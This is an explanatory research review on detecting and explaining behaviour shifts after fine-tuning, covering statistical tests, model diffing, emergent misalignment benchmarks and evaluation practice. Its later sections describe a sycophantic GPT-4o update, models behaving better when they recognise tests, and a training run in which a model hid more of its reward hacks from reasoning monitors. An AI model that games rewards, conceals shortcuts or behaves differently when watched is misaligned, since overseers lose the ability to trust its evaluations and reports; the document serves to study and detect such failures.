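# Detecting and Explaining Behaviour Changes in Fine-Tuned Language Models

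## What is the difference between detecting a behaviour change and explaining it?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset than the one it was first trained on. Companies use it to make a model follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests, answer questions in medicine or law, or write in a house style. The same training can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. For example, fine-tuning on medical texts may make a model better at naming diseases but worse at telling people to call an ambulance.

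Detecting a behaviour change means establishing that the reference model (the model before fine-tuning) and the updated model (the model after fine-tuning) behave differently. Explaining the change means establishing what produced it. Comparing the two models' answers is often enough to detect a change, but explaining it may also require examining the training data or the computations inside both models. Researchers disagree about how useful that extra work is.

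### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It writes a reply by choosing one token, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. Each computation runs through a stack of layers, and a small model such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B has 24. The layers use large matrices of numbers called weights.

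Training adjusts the weights. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts with example replies. An algorithm computes how a slight change in each weight would affect the probability of those replies, then adjusts every weight slightly to make them more likely. Reinforcement learning replaces the examples with a score, called the reward, on the model's own replies. Neither procedure specifies which internal computation should change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, observes that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Training can therefore have side effects, because many different internal changes would fit the same training examples.

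Full fine-tuning can alter every weight. A cheaper method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. If W is a weight matrix with d rows and k columns, the updated model uses, up to a constant factor,

W′ = W + UV

where U has d rows and r columns, V has r rows and k columns, and r is small. With d and k both at 4,096 and r at 16, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while U and V together hold 131,072, less than one per cent as many. Researchers like LoRA for experiments because the whole change sits in U and V, where they can study it separately or delete it. A small addition to the weights can still have a large effect on behaviour.

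Unlike weights, activations change from one prompt to the next. An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer for a given token, or equivalently a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some property of the text or of the model's behaviour varies. For example, prompts from people in danger might lie further along a certain direction than prompts from people with a cold. If v is a vector of length one along that direction and h is an activation, the dot product h·v measures how strongly the property is present. Steering means adding a multiple of v to h, or subtracting one, while the model writes. Researchers describe a behaviour's mechanism, meaning the representations and computations that produce it, partly in terms of such directions.

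### What each kind of method needs

Someone who uses a model through a website usually sees only text, but they can still give both versions the same prompts and count the answers of interest. Some services also return token probabilities, which can reveal a change that doesn't appear in the text. Suppose the probability that a reply opens with "Call" falls from 95% to 55%, while the probability that it opens with "Wait" rises from 2% to 40%. If the model always writes its most likely token, the reply still opens with "Call".

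With access to weights and activations, researchers can compare the two models layer by layer. They can also use activation patching, which means copying activations from one model into the other to see whether the behaviour transfers. With the training data, they can try to trace a behaviour to particular examples. Researchers may have one kind of access without the other. A company that releases a model's weights often keeps the training data private, and a customer who fine-tunes a model through a paid service has the fine-tuning data but cannot see the model's activations.

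### When a difference counts as a behaviour shift

"The model has changed" is too vague to check. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, offer a stricter formulation. They consider a sequence of model versions, each made from the one before by some intervention, and require a metric B that assigns a number to every version: a refusal rate, say, or a score on a test. The change from one version to the next is

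ΔB = B(updated) − B(reference)

and a behaviour shift has occurred when the size of ΔB, up or down, exceeds a threshold ε. The choice of ε depends on the metric and on the use of the model.

Their invented example is a chatbot that gives medical advice. The test prompts describe emergencies, and B is the percentage of replies that tell the user to get immediate help. The original version scores 85%, and fine-tuning on medical knowledge raises the score to 90%. The next version adds a prompt that makes the model reason step by step, and the score falls to 20%. With ε set at 10 percentage points, the 70-point fall counts as a shift but the 5-point rise does not. The last update changes only the prompt, not the weights, so the definition covers more than fine-tuning, but the calculation is the same for a fine-tuned model.

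Whether a change counts as a shift depends on the metric and the threshold. A team that had set ε at 3 points would have recorded the first update as a shift too. The formula also compares each version only with its immediate predecessor, so it can miss a gradual decline. A score that falls from 85% to 79% to 73% never crosses a 10-point threshold in one step, although the total loss is 12 points. Developers can guard against this by also comparing every version with a fixed early one. Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. If an update makes the chatbot start sending ten heart-attack patients to hospital and stop sending ten stroke patients, B stays the same. Ciaperoni and colleagues therefore define B for single prompts as well as for a whole test set.

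### Three meanings of "why"

A score of 20% is a good reason to stop a release. It gives the developers no hint of what to fix, and when they ask why the score fell they may have any of these questions in mind:

- Which training data, or which reward, caused the change?
- Which internal components carry it?
- Why did training arrive at this solution, when others would have fitted the data as well?

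Researchers have separate methods for training-data attribution, for analysing circuits (groups of components that carry out a computation together) and for studying learning dynamics, and Barez and colleagues give each topic its own chapter. Answering a question about one topic can leave questions about the others unanswered.

Imagine that the fall in urgent-care advice follows a fine-tune on 5,000 exchanges between doctors and patients, and that 300 of the doctors' replies tell people with chest pain to wait and see. The developers delete the 300, repeat the training, and the score stays at 90%. They now know which data did the damage. They do not know where in the network the damage sat, and the data alone would not tell them, because similar training can work through different parts of different models. When Ciaperoni and colleagues fine-tuned several models on bad medical advice, their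 measurements pointed to the third-to-last of 24 layers in the smallest one and to layer 13 of 32 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. (They used a different similarity measure for the larger models, so the method may account for some of the contrast.)

Now suppose the developers start with the model's internals and copy the activations of one layer from the reference model into the updated model, and the urgent-care advice comes back. This shows that the layer carries the change, but not what caused it. The cause could be the 300 replies or a reward based on human raters who marked down alarming answers, and both might change the layer in the same way.

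Even a team that knew the data and the layer would still have to explain why training produced one solution rather than another. The 300 replies fit both a narrow rule, such as advising delay for chest pain, and a broad one, such as playing down every kind of danger. Which rule the model learns may depend on what it already represented and on which change makes the examples likely fastest. The problem is clearest in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples produces broadly harmful behaviour. Researchers who study it choose the bad examples themselves, so they know the cause in the data, but they still have to explain why the harm spread. However, the chatbot's developers could not use a general theory of why training favours broad rules to identify which 300 replies to delete.

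The answers also have different uses. Knowing which data caused the change lets developers clean the dataset and retrain. Knowing which component is responsible lets them intervene in the model they already have. Predicting the effect of the next fine-tune seems to depend most on knowing why training settles where it does, since a behaviour's current location does not by itself determine where further training will move it.

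### Comparing two models

Most tools for explaining neural networks examine one model at a time. Feature attribution, for example, scores each word in a prompt by its influence on the reply. Applied only to the updated chatbot, it might give "mild" a high score in a message about mild chest pain. But "mild" may have influenced the reference model's reply just as much, and finding out requires measuring that model too. Ciaperoni and colleagues regard this as a limit of every single-model method, however good. In their illustration, comparing the two models shows that words playing down the symptoms gained influence after the update, while "chest pain" and "shortness of breath" lost it.

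The systematic comparison of two models is called model diffing, after the "diff" that programmers use to list the lines that differ between two versions of a file. In a 2024 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability researchers trace the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. A software reviewer who has approved one version of a program reads only what has changed since, and a safety reviewer might hope to do the same with a model. Evan Hubinger gave an early public description in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019). In his account, Olah, who led the Clarity team, saw model diffing as a way to compare models at the level of concepts and abstractions, which an overseer could use to follow how a model evolves during training. Researchers now also use the term for comparisons of outputs.

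How useful a diff is for studying fine-tuning depends on how much fine-tuning changes the model. The Transformer Circuits Thread article cites several results suggesting that a fine-tuned model mostly keeps the mechanisms of the model it came from. If so, the list of differences could be short enough to read. If fine-tuning rebuilt large parts of the network, reviewing the differences would be almost as hard as reviewing the whole model.

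### Ten requirements for an explanation

A list of internal differences does not explain a behaviour change, because fine-tuning also changes many things unrelated to that behaviour. Measures of similarity between layers can show where two models diverge, but not whether the divergence affects the behaviour. Activation patching can show that it does, but the result may mean little to an auditor. Ciaperoni and colleagues therefore propose ten requirements, in four groups. One is for a placebo fine-tune, a control model trained in the same way but on data without the suspected cause. The last column of the table gives their assessment of how far an investigator could get with only text.

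| Group | Requirement | What it involves | With text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparability | Aligned measurement | Measuring both models with the same prompts, settings and tools | Possible |
| | Localisation | Tying the shift to particular layers or components | Only to types of prompt or topic |
| | Contrastive relevance | Picking out differences that go with the shift and setting aside those that also occur when behaviour is stable | Possible, but coarser |
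| Validity | Robustness | Getting the same result with reworded prompts and repeated training runs | Possible |
| | Specificity | Separating the effect of this fine-tuning from general drift | Needs a placebo fine-tune, not internals |
| Actionability | Causal verifiability | Making predictions that an intervention could refute | Only through changes to the prompt |
| | Operability | Finding something developers can adjust with little collateral damage | Only external controls, such as system prompts and guardrails |
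| Monitoring | Onset localisation | Finding when in training the explanatory factors first appear | Needs intermediate versions, not internals |
| | Traceability | Linking each claim to datasets, prompts and settings | Partly; the developer must disclose the rest |
| | Clarity and calibrated claims | Writing for the audience and keeping correlation apart from causal evidence | Possible |

Without access to a model's internals, only localisation, causal verifiability and operability suffer much. The distinction between detection and explanation is therefore different from the distinction between studying a model from outside and studying it from inside. For example, anyone who can train a placebo fine-tune and compare answers can gather good evidence about which data caused a shift without examining activations.

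Ciaperoni and colleagues also argue that the law already calls for explanations of this kind, reading the EU AI Act as requiring providers to document causal chains for substantial modifications. The text of the Act supports a weaker claim. Under Article 43, in the European Commission's online edition, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Annex IV requires technical documentation to state how a version relates to earlier ones. Article 73 refers to a causal link between the AI system and a serious incident, but the investigation that must follow consists of a risk assessment and corrective action, with no mention of internal mechanisms. The closest provision is in an amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which empowers the EU's AI Office to order "explanations relating to" the systems it supervises,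 without specifying their kind. The amendment also postpones the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Output tests and a careful record of changes might well satisfy all these provisions, and Ciaperoni and colleagues caution that their own sample report does not establish legal compliance.

### Is it enough to compare outputs?

The opposing view is that developers can detect and study behaviour shifts by comparative evaluation and need no special methods of explanation. Ciaperoni and colleagues give this view one sentence before rejecting it, but there is more to be said for it. Models do harm through their outputs, so outputs are the natural thing to test. Developers can rerun their tests after every update, however small, and don't need to predict a failure that they can catch before release. They may not need a theory to repair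 the model either, since they can change the data, retrain and test again, much as doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked.

Ciaperoni and colleagues reply that evaluation only describes behaviour changes. The range of possible prompts is practically unlimited, so any finite set of tests will detect symptoms without revealing their causes. Developers who do not know the mechanism behind a change cannot anticipate the next one or target a fix, and models "may pass audits yet fail after minor updates".

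Two models might give identical answers to every prompt in an audit for different reasons. In one, training has removed a harmful tendency. In the other, the tendency is intact, but training has added something that suppresses it on prompts like those in the audit. A little further fine-tuning on an unrelated task could wear away that suppression and bring the tendency back in the second model, but not in the first. Output tests could not tell the two apart beforehand unless they included a prompt on which the suppression fails, but a comparison of internals might. This scenario is plausible because the Transformer Circuits Thread article cites findings that fine-tuning can mask a model's capabilities in a way that is easy to reverse. Those findings don't show that current tools can recognise such a case, and specialists are cautious about whether they can. Barez and colleagues hold that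 behaviour-based safety measures are not robust against sophisticated failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. They also write that it is unclear whether present mechanistic methods can handle the failures that behavioural methods miss.

Ciaperoni and colleagues mostly assert their reply rather than test it. They cite no experiment for the claim about prediction. In their demonstration, patching and steering restored some of the safer behaviour in models they had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, which is evidence that developers can act on the internal difference the demonstration found. They did not fine-tune the models again to see whether they could predict the result from the explanation. They did not examine intermediate versions, so nobody knows whether the internal change came before the visible one. They also did not compare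 their repairs with retraining on corrected data, the obvious alternative.

Each part of the claim is testable. To test prediction, researchers would record a forecast based on a model's internals before a later update, then compare its accuracy with that of a forecast based only on output tests. To test precision, they would compare a mechanism-based repair with ordinary retraining that fixes the target behaviour equally well, and measure how much each damages the model's other behaviour. To test durability, they would fine-tune both repaired models again on harmless data and check in which one the old behaviour returns.

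## How do tests of outputs show that a known behaviour has changed?

Developers can test only a sample of prompts and replies, so the original and fine-tuned models will usually get somewhat different scores even if fine-tuning changed nothing. A test of outputs has to separate the effect of fine-tuning from random variation in the sample.

In most tests, evaluators send the same prompts to the reference model and the updated model, with the same settings, and collect one or more replies to each prompt. They score each reply by a rule, such as 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else, and then use a statistical test to compare the two models' scores.

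### Collecting and scoring replies

Language models usually pick each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities they compute, so the same prompt can produce a refusal once and a full answer the next time. Evaluators can turn this randomness off by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely token. Even then, the replies can vary. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain that computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of the additions, which varies with the hardware and the other requests being processed. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and this changes the rest of the reply. They cite measurements in which the accuracy of reasoning models varied by up to 9% although nobody had intentionally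 changed the model. It is therefore sensible to compare the reference model with itself first, to measure how much the results vary when the model has not changed.

A fixed rule can score a multiple-choice answer or the result of a sum. For open-ended replies, evaluators usually ask another language model to act as judge. For a benchmark described later, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) used two judges from different companies. Each judge rated every reply from 0 to 100 for a named behaviour, such as deception, and separately for coherence. The researchers set aside replies with a coherence score of 50 or less and counted a reply as misaligned if its behaviour score was below 30.

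Domingues and colleagues cite work by Gupta and colleagues in which changing the judge or the cut-off substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment for identical replies. Using one judge for both models removes only part of this problem, because if fine-tuning makes replies shorter or changes their format, the judge may score them differently even where the advice is the same.

### Comparing answers prompt by prompt

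Suppose the developers of a medical chatbot test it on 1,000 descriptions of emergencies. The reference model urges immediate help in 850 cases and the updated model in 830. If the two scores are treated as independent, like polls of two different groups, the 2-point difference has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A drop at least this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time, so most researchers would not call it significant.

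But both models answered the same prompts, and the pairing carries information:

| | Reference model urges immediate help | Reference model does not |
|---|---|---|
| Updated model urges immediate help | 810 | 20 |
| Updated model does not | 40 | 130 |

The models agree in 940 cases, which give no evidence about which model is better. The other 60 cases are flips, 40 for the worse and 20 for the better. If fine-tuning had made no overall difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin toss, and the probability of 40 or more flips for the worse would be about 0.7%. This calculation is the exact one-sided form of McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947 and Kübler and colleagues adapted to language models.

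They also give a formula for the test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real decline. With N prompts, a true fall of δ and a share f of prompts that flip, and accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm,

power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − δ√(N/f))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 80% power, N has to be about 6.2 × f/δ². Detecting a fall of 1 percentage point takes about 6,200 prompts if 10% of answers flip, but only about 1,240 if 2% do. In their own experiments, Kübler and colleagues could attribute drops in accuracy as small as 0.3% to real degradation.

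They studied models compressed to reduce running costs, not fine-tuned ones. The same mathematics applies to fine-tuning, but fine-tuning may well flip more answers than compression does, which would make pairing less helpful. They also advise dropping prompts whose answers rarely flip, which let them cut one benchmark by almost half. That advice needs care with fine-tuning, because an answer that was stable through the last three updates could flip after the next one.

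A change can be statistically significant but too small to count as a behaviour shift. In the chatbot example, the 95% confidence interval for the decline runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points. The decline is very probably real, but it is not a behaviour shift because the threshold ε is 10 points. With enough prompts, even a decline of a tenth of a point would be significant. To show that a shift has occurred, developers need an interval that lies wholly beyond ε, not just one that excludes zero.

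### Comparing whole distributions of replies

A yes-or-no score throws away most of what a reply contains. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, developed a test that compares the full range of replies to a prompt. It can measure the effect of changing the prompt or of changing the model. For two models it works as follows:

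1. Draw k replies from each model and convert every reply into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning.
2. Compute how similar the reference model's replies are to one another, and how similar they are to the updated model's replies.
3. Measure the distance between these two sets of similarities. The distance, T, is the effect size.
4. Pool all the replies, divide them at random into two groups of k, and compute T again. Repeat this B times.
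5. If the shuffled T is at least as large as the real one in c of the B repeats, the p-value is (1 + c)/(1 + B).

If 4 of 999 shuffles give a T at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.005. The shuffling needs no new replies, which limits the compute required. Rauba and colleagues point out that a high p-value means only that the chosen similarity measure detected no difference. For example, "Go to hospital now" and "No need to go to hospital now" may lie close together in an embedding that mostly reflects topic.

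In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had models write fictional reviews and news stories, then measured features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is sensitive to differences in average, spread and shape, to compare the distributions of each feature. The method could distinguish between OpenAI models using only their text. A company that rents a model through an online service could use it to detect that the provider has replaced the model without notice.

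Testing many features raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 64% even if nothing has changed. Dima and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each would need a p-value below 0.25%. The same problem arises when a developer runs 20 safety benchmarks and reports only the one whose score changed.

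Whole-distribution tests are better at showing that a model has changed than at showing that it has become less safe. They would quickly detect that a chatbot had been fine-tuned to write in a house style, but a dangerous answer in one reply out of a thousand would barely change the distribution of outputs.

### How many replies are enough?

If a behaviour appears in a share p of replies, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a behaviour with a true rate of 0.1%, the chance of seeing no cases in 1,000 replies is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A 95% chance of seeing at least one case requires about 3,000 replies. By the same arithmetic, if n replies contain no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. After 1,000 replies with no cases, the rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 cases a day in a product with a million daily conversations.

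Seeing a behaviour once is easier than showing that it has become more common. For two independent samples, a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, each model must produce

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

replies. To tell a rate of 2% from a rate of 3%, n comes to about 3,800. To tell 2% from 2.5% it is about 13,800, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample. Pairing can reduce these numbers when the two models fail on mostly the same prompts.

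The formulas assume independent replies, but ten replies to one prompt tend to resemble each other. If each prompt gets m replies and replies to the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is the total number of replies divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 380 prompts, ten replies to each and ρ at 0.3, the 3,800 replies are equivalent to about 1,030 independent ones. More replies per prompt make the estimate for those 380 prompts more precise, but they give little information about other prompts.

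Training is another source of variation. Fine-tuning starts from a random seed, a number that determines things like the order of the examples, and a different seed produces a somewhat different model. This matters a great deal to anyone who wants to show that a dataset causes a change, though not to a developer who only wants to know whether the model they are about to sell has changed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study by Canada's National Research Council for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, therefore calls for several rounds of fine-tuning as well as several rounds of generating and scoring replies.

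### Ordinary fine-tuning moves safety scores in both directions

*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of ordinary fine-tuning, covering 100 models. These include widely used medical and legal fine-tunes, and controlled adaptations of open models that could be compared with their base models. The tests used general safety benchmarks and benchmarks specific to each field. Fine-tuning on harmless data produced large changes in measured safety, which varied from model to model. Models often improved on some benchmarks while getting worse on others. Khan and colleagues conclude that a base model's safety assessment, which companies and regulators usually rely on, does not carry over to models fine-tuned from it.

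Smaller studies have also measured large drops in refusals after fine-tuning. *SafeTune* (2026) reports 16 LoRA fine-tunes, each a single pass through a harmless dataset. Fifteen of them had lower refusal scores, averaged over seven benchmarks, than their reference models, and the largest drop was 64.5 percentage points. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, researchers trained several chat models on 5,000 message pairs from a booking service's customer support. Before this training, the models gave strong refusals to an average of 42.6% of the harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Afterwards the figure was in single digits, and the drop was largest when the training messages contained personal information.

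Medical fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe, so the category is evidently too broad to predict even the direction of the change. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with a medically fine-tuned version and finds the fine-tuned one worse on all six safety measures, which include fairness between demographic groups and consistency when information conflicts. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) finds that the UltraMedical family of medical models was consistently safer than its base models, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

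Whether a behaviour appears to have increased or decreased in a single model can also depend on the benchmark. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After fine-tuning, the model gave harmful replies much less often than before on one benchmark, SORRY-Bench, but more often on another, BeaverTails-Intent. Collecting more replies would not resolve this difference, because the benchmarks measure responses to different kinds of request.

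A fall in a safety score might also reflect general damage, since a model that has become worse at everything may also become worse at refusing. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) tested this by comparing fine-tuning with random changes to the model's weights. An ordinary instruction fine-tune raised the rate of unsafe replies in Korean, as scored by an automatic safety classifier, by 14.1 points (95% interval 9.6 to 18.9). Two random changes to the original model's weights, each as large as the change from fine-tuning, moved the rate by +0.3 and −0.3 points, and both intervals included zero. In another experiment, fine-tuning on news summaries made the model better at summarising, but the rate still rose by 4.5 points. These analyses were exploratory, but they suggest that general damage does not explain the whole rise.

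### One misalignment score can hide several shifts

A single score for emergent misalignment can hide which behaviours have changed. Most researchers measure the effect as the share of misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues, who first reported it. Domingues and colleagues built the EMERGE benchmark to score eight behaviours separately: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination (making up facts) and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). It has 3,202 test items, roughly 400 for each behaviour.

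The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, which gave 104 updated models. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones. The controls barely shifted from their reference models, so neither fine-tuning as such nor the wording of the test prompts explains the results. The researchers also removed test items from the same field as the training data. For example, a model trained to write insecure code was not asked about malware, because bad answers there would only show that it had learned what it was trained to do.

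If r is the rate of a behaviour in the reference model and r′ the rate in the updated model, EMERGE reports

Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r)

This is how much the result worsened after fine-tuning, as a fraction of the most it could have worsened, where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result.

Models fine-tuned on insecure code scored 0.00 on the eight standard questions, averaged over the eight models, but their Δ for discrimination was 0.18. Models fine-tuned on one of the mathematics datasets also scored 0.00, with a Δ of 0.31 for deception. The reference models already gave deceptive answers to between 46% and 70% of the items, so a Δ of 0.31 corresponds to a rise of very roughly 9 to 17 percentage points, which is still a substantial shift that the standard questions did not detect.

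Over the 104 models, the score on the standard questions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average of the eight shifts, so it gives a fair idea of how much has gone wrong overall. But it is a poor guide to what has gone wrong. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Asking more questions of the same sort hardly helps, since the eight questions left 40.5% of the variation in the profiles unexplained and an extended set of 56 left 35.8%.

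For EMERGE, Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset with only one seed, so their intervals do not reflect variation between training runs. Some of the measured shift may reflect lost ability, particularly in Mistral's Ministral-3-14B, which had the largest average shift and also lost 6.7 points on capability tests. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B barely changed on any dataset, but the LoRA set-up adjusted the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers. The model may be less prone to emergent misalignment, or the training may have been less able to change it.

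### When nobody has written the test

Statistics can only help with behaviours that someone has decided to measure. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's scores on standard tests had generally looked good, as had the results of an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and decided to release the update on the basis of the good results.

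The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. The A/B test also relied partly on users' approval. If people like flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the A/B test, so the test's favourable result was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its pre-release tests, which should catch a repeat of this failure, but finding behaviours that nobody has listed requires open-ended searches.

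### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave better when a prompt looks like a test than it does in ordinary use. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) considers evaluation awareness together with deliberate underperformance, where a model hides what it can do, in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

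Evaluation awareness is a particular problem for comparisons because fine-tuning can change it. Suppose two models both give harmful replies to 10% of real requests of a certain kind. They respond to test prompts in the same way, except that they never give harmful replies to prompts they recognise as tests. If the reference model recognises 20% of the test prompts and the updated model recognises 60%, the measured rate of harmful replies falls from 8% to 4%, although the rate for real requests is unchanged. A larger sample would only make this false improvement more statistically significant.

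A model can also pass a test without recognising that it is being tested, if the test lacks the cue that triggers the behaviour. Domingues and colleagues cite experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which, after some remedies for emergent misalignment, models passed standard evaluations but still misbehaved when the prompt supplied certain contexts.

Evaluators can make tests harder for a model to recognise by drawing prompts from real conversations. They can also read the reasoning that many models write before answering and count how often it mentions a test. This count is informative only if the reasoning remains an accurate record of how the model reached its answer, and training can make it less accurate.

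### When training changes what the test reads

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe an accident at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied, by mistake, to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. The model could now avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them.

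Google estimated the effect from a small training run that was not part of any product. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from the company's safety report. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Anyone who monitored the reasoning for such terms would have concluded that hacking was declining. But features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

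If the 26% rise is in the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start of training there were 126 at the end, and unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to about 46. Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention its hacks less often. Someone had to check the solutions to see that hacking itself had increased.

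## How can evaluators find changes they did not think to test for?

OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update partly because it had no test for sycophancy. Evaluators can avoid depending on a list of known problems by first collecting answers from the original and updated models, then looking for any systematic difference. People cannot read thousands of pairs of answers after every update, so researchers use other language models to do most of the reading.

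This can cause false alarms, because a language model can name some difference between almost any two answers, even two from the same model. Evaluators therefore need to test each proposed difference on answers that were not used to propose it.

### Proposing differences and testing them

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, describe a search that needs only the text of the two models' answers:

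1. Send the same prompts to both models. Kempf and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. Show each pair of answers to a language model, in this case Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ask it to list the differences, such as "Model A is more verbose".
3. Replace "Model A" and "Model B" with a neutral placeholder, convert each description into an embedding, and group similar embeddings into clusters. The placeholder puts all remarks about verbosity in one cluster, whichever model they refer to.
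4. Ask the language model to summarise each cluster as one short hypothesis.
5. Restore the names and count how often each model was the more verbose one. If neither accounts for at least 65% of the descriptions, discard the cluster.
6. Test the remaining hypotheses on answers to 500 new prompts.

For the test, a language model acts as judge. It receives a hypothesis, a prompt and the two answers in random order, without knowing which model the hypothesis refers to. It then picks the answer that fits the hypothesis better, or neither. Let J be 1 if the judge picks the model that the hypothesis predicts, −1 if it picks the other model and 0 if it picks neither. Over n prompts, a hypothesis h has

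frequency f(h) = (number of prompts with J ≠ 0) / n

accuracy acc(h) = (number of prompts with J = 1) / (number of prompts with J ≠ 0)

Frequency measures how often the behaviour appears, and accuracy measures how reliably it distinguishes the models when it appears. A hypothesis that does not help distinguish the models would have an accuracy of about 50%.

Earlier work used a single score, roughly equivalent to f × (2 × acc − 1), where f is the fraction of prompts a hypothesis applies to and acc is how often it is right on those prompts. A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.1, as does one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time. Kempf and colleagues report f and acc separately because anyone looking for rare but dangerous advice would want to tell these two hypotheses apart.

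### What the search found and missed

They compared this method with one that uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary entries, called latents, often match recognisable concepts. Researchers usually use SAEs to study the model under test, but here the SAE is applied to a separate "reader" model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, as it processes the prompts and the finished answers. Latents that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's become candidate hypotheses. The SAE method therefore describes output text and does not inspect the internals of the models under test.

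The two methods performed about equally well on three pairs of models, although when the researchers compared two Gemini releases, average accuracy was 72% for the SAE method and 63% for the method that used only language models. The latter produced more abstract hypotheses, which described behaviour, while the SAE method's hypotheses often described words or punctuation.

One pair consisted of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice, training that causes emergent misalignment. Both methods detected the harmful advice. The hypothesis that the fine-tuned model "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 test prompts. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy extends down to about 80%. The fine-tuned model also gave shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens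 against 496, and this difference had a frequency of 82.6%. Ranking hypotheses by frequency alone would therefore have put answer length far above harmful advice.

The Gemini comparison used the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a newer preview. Both methods found changes that Google had not documented, including more structured formatting in the preview. When the researchers checked the formatting change by counting, they found tables in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, and typeset equations in 5.2% and 11.1% respectively.

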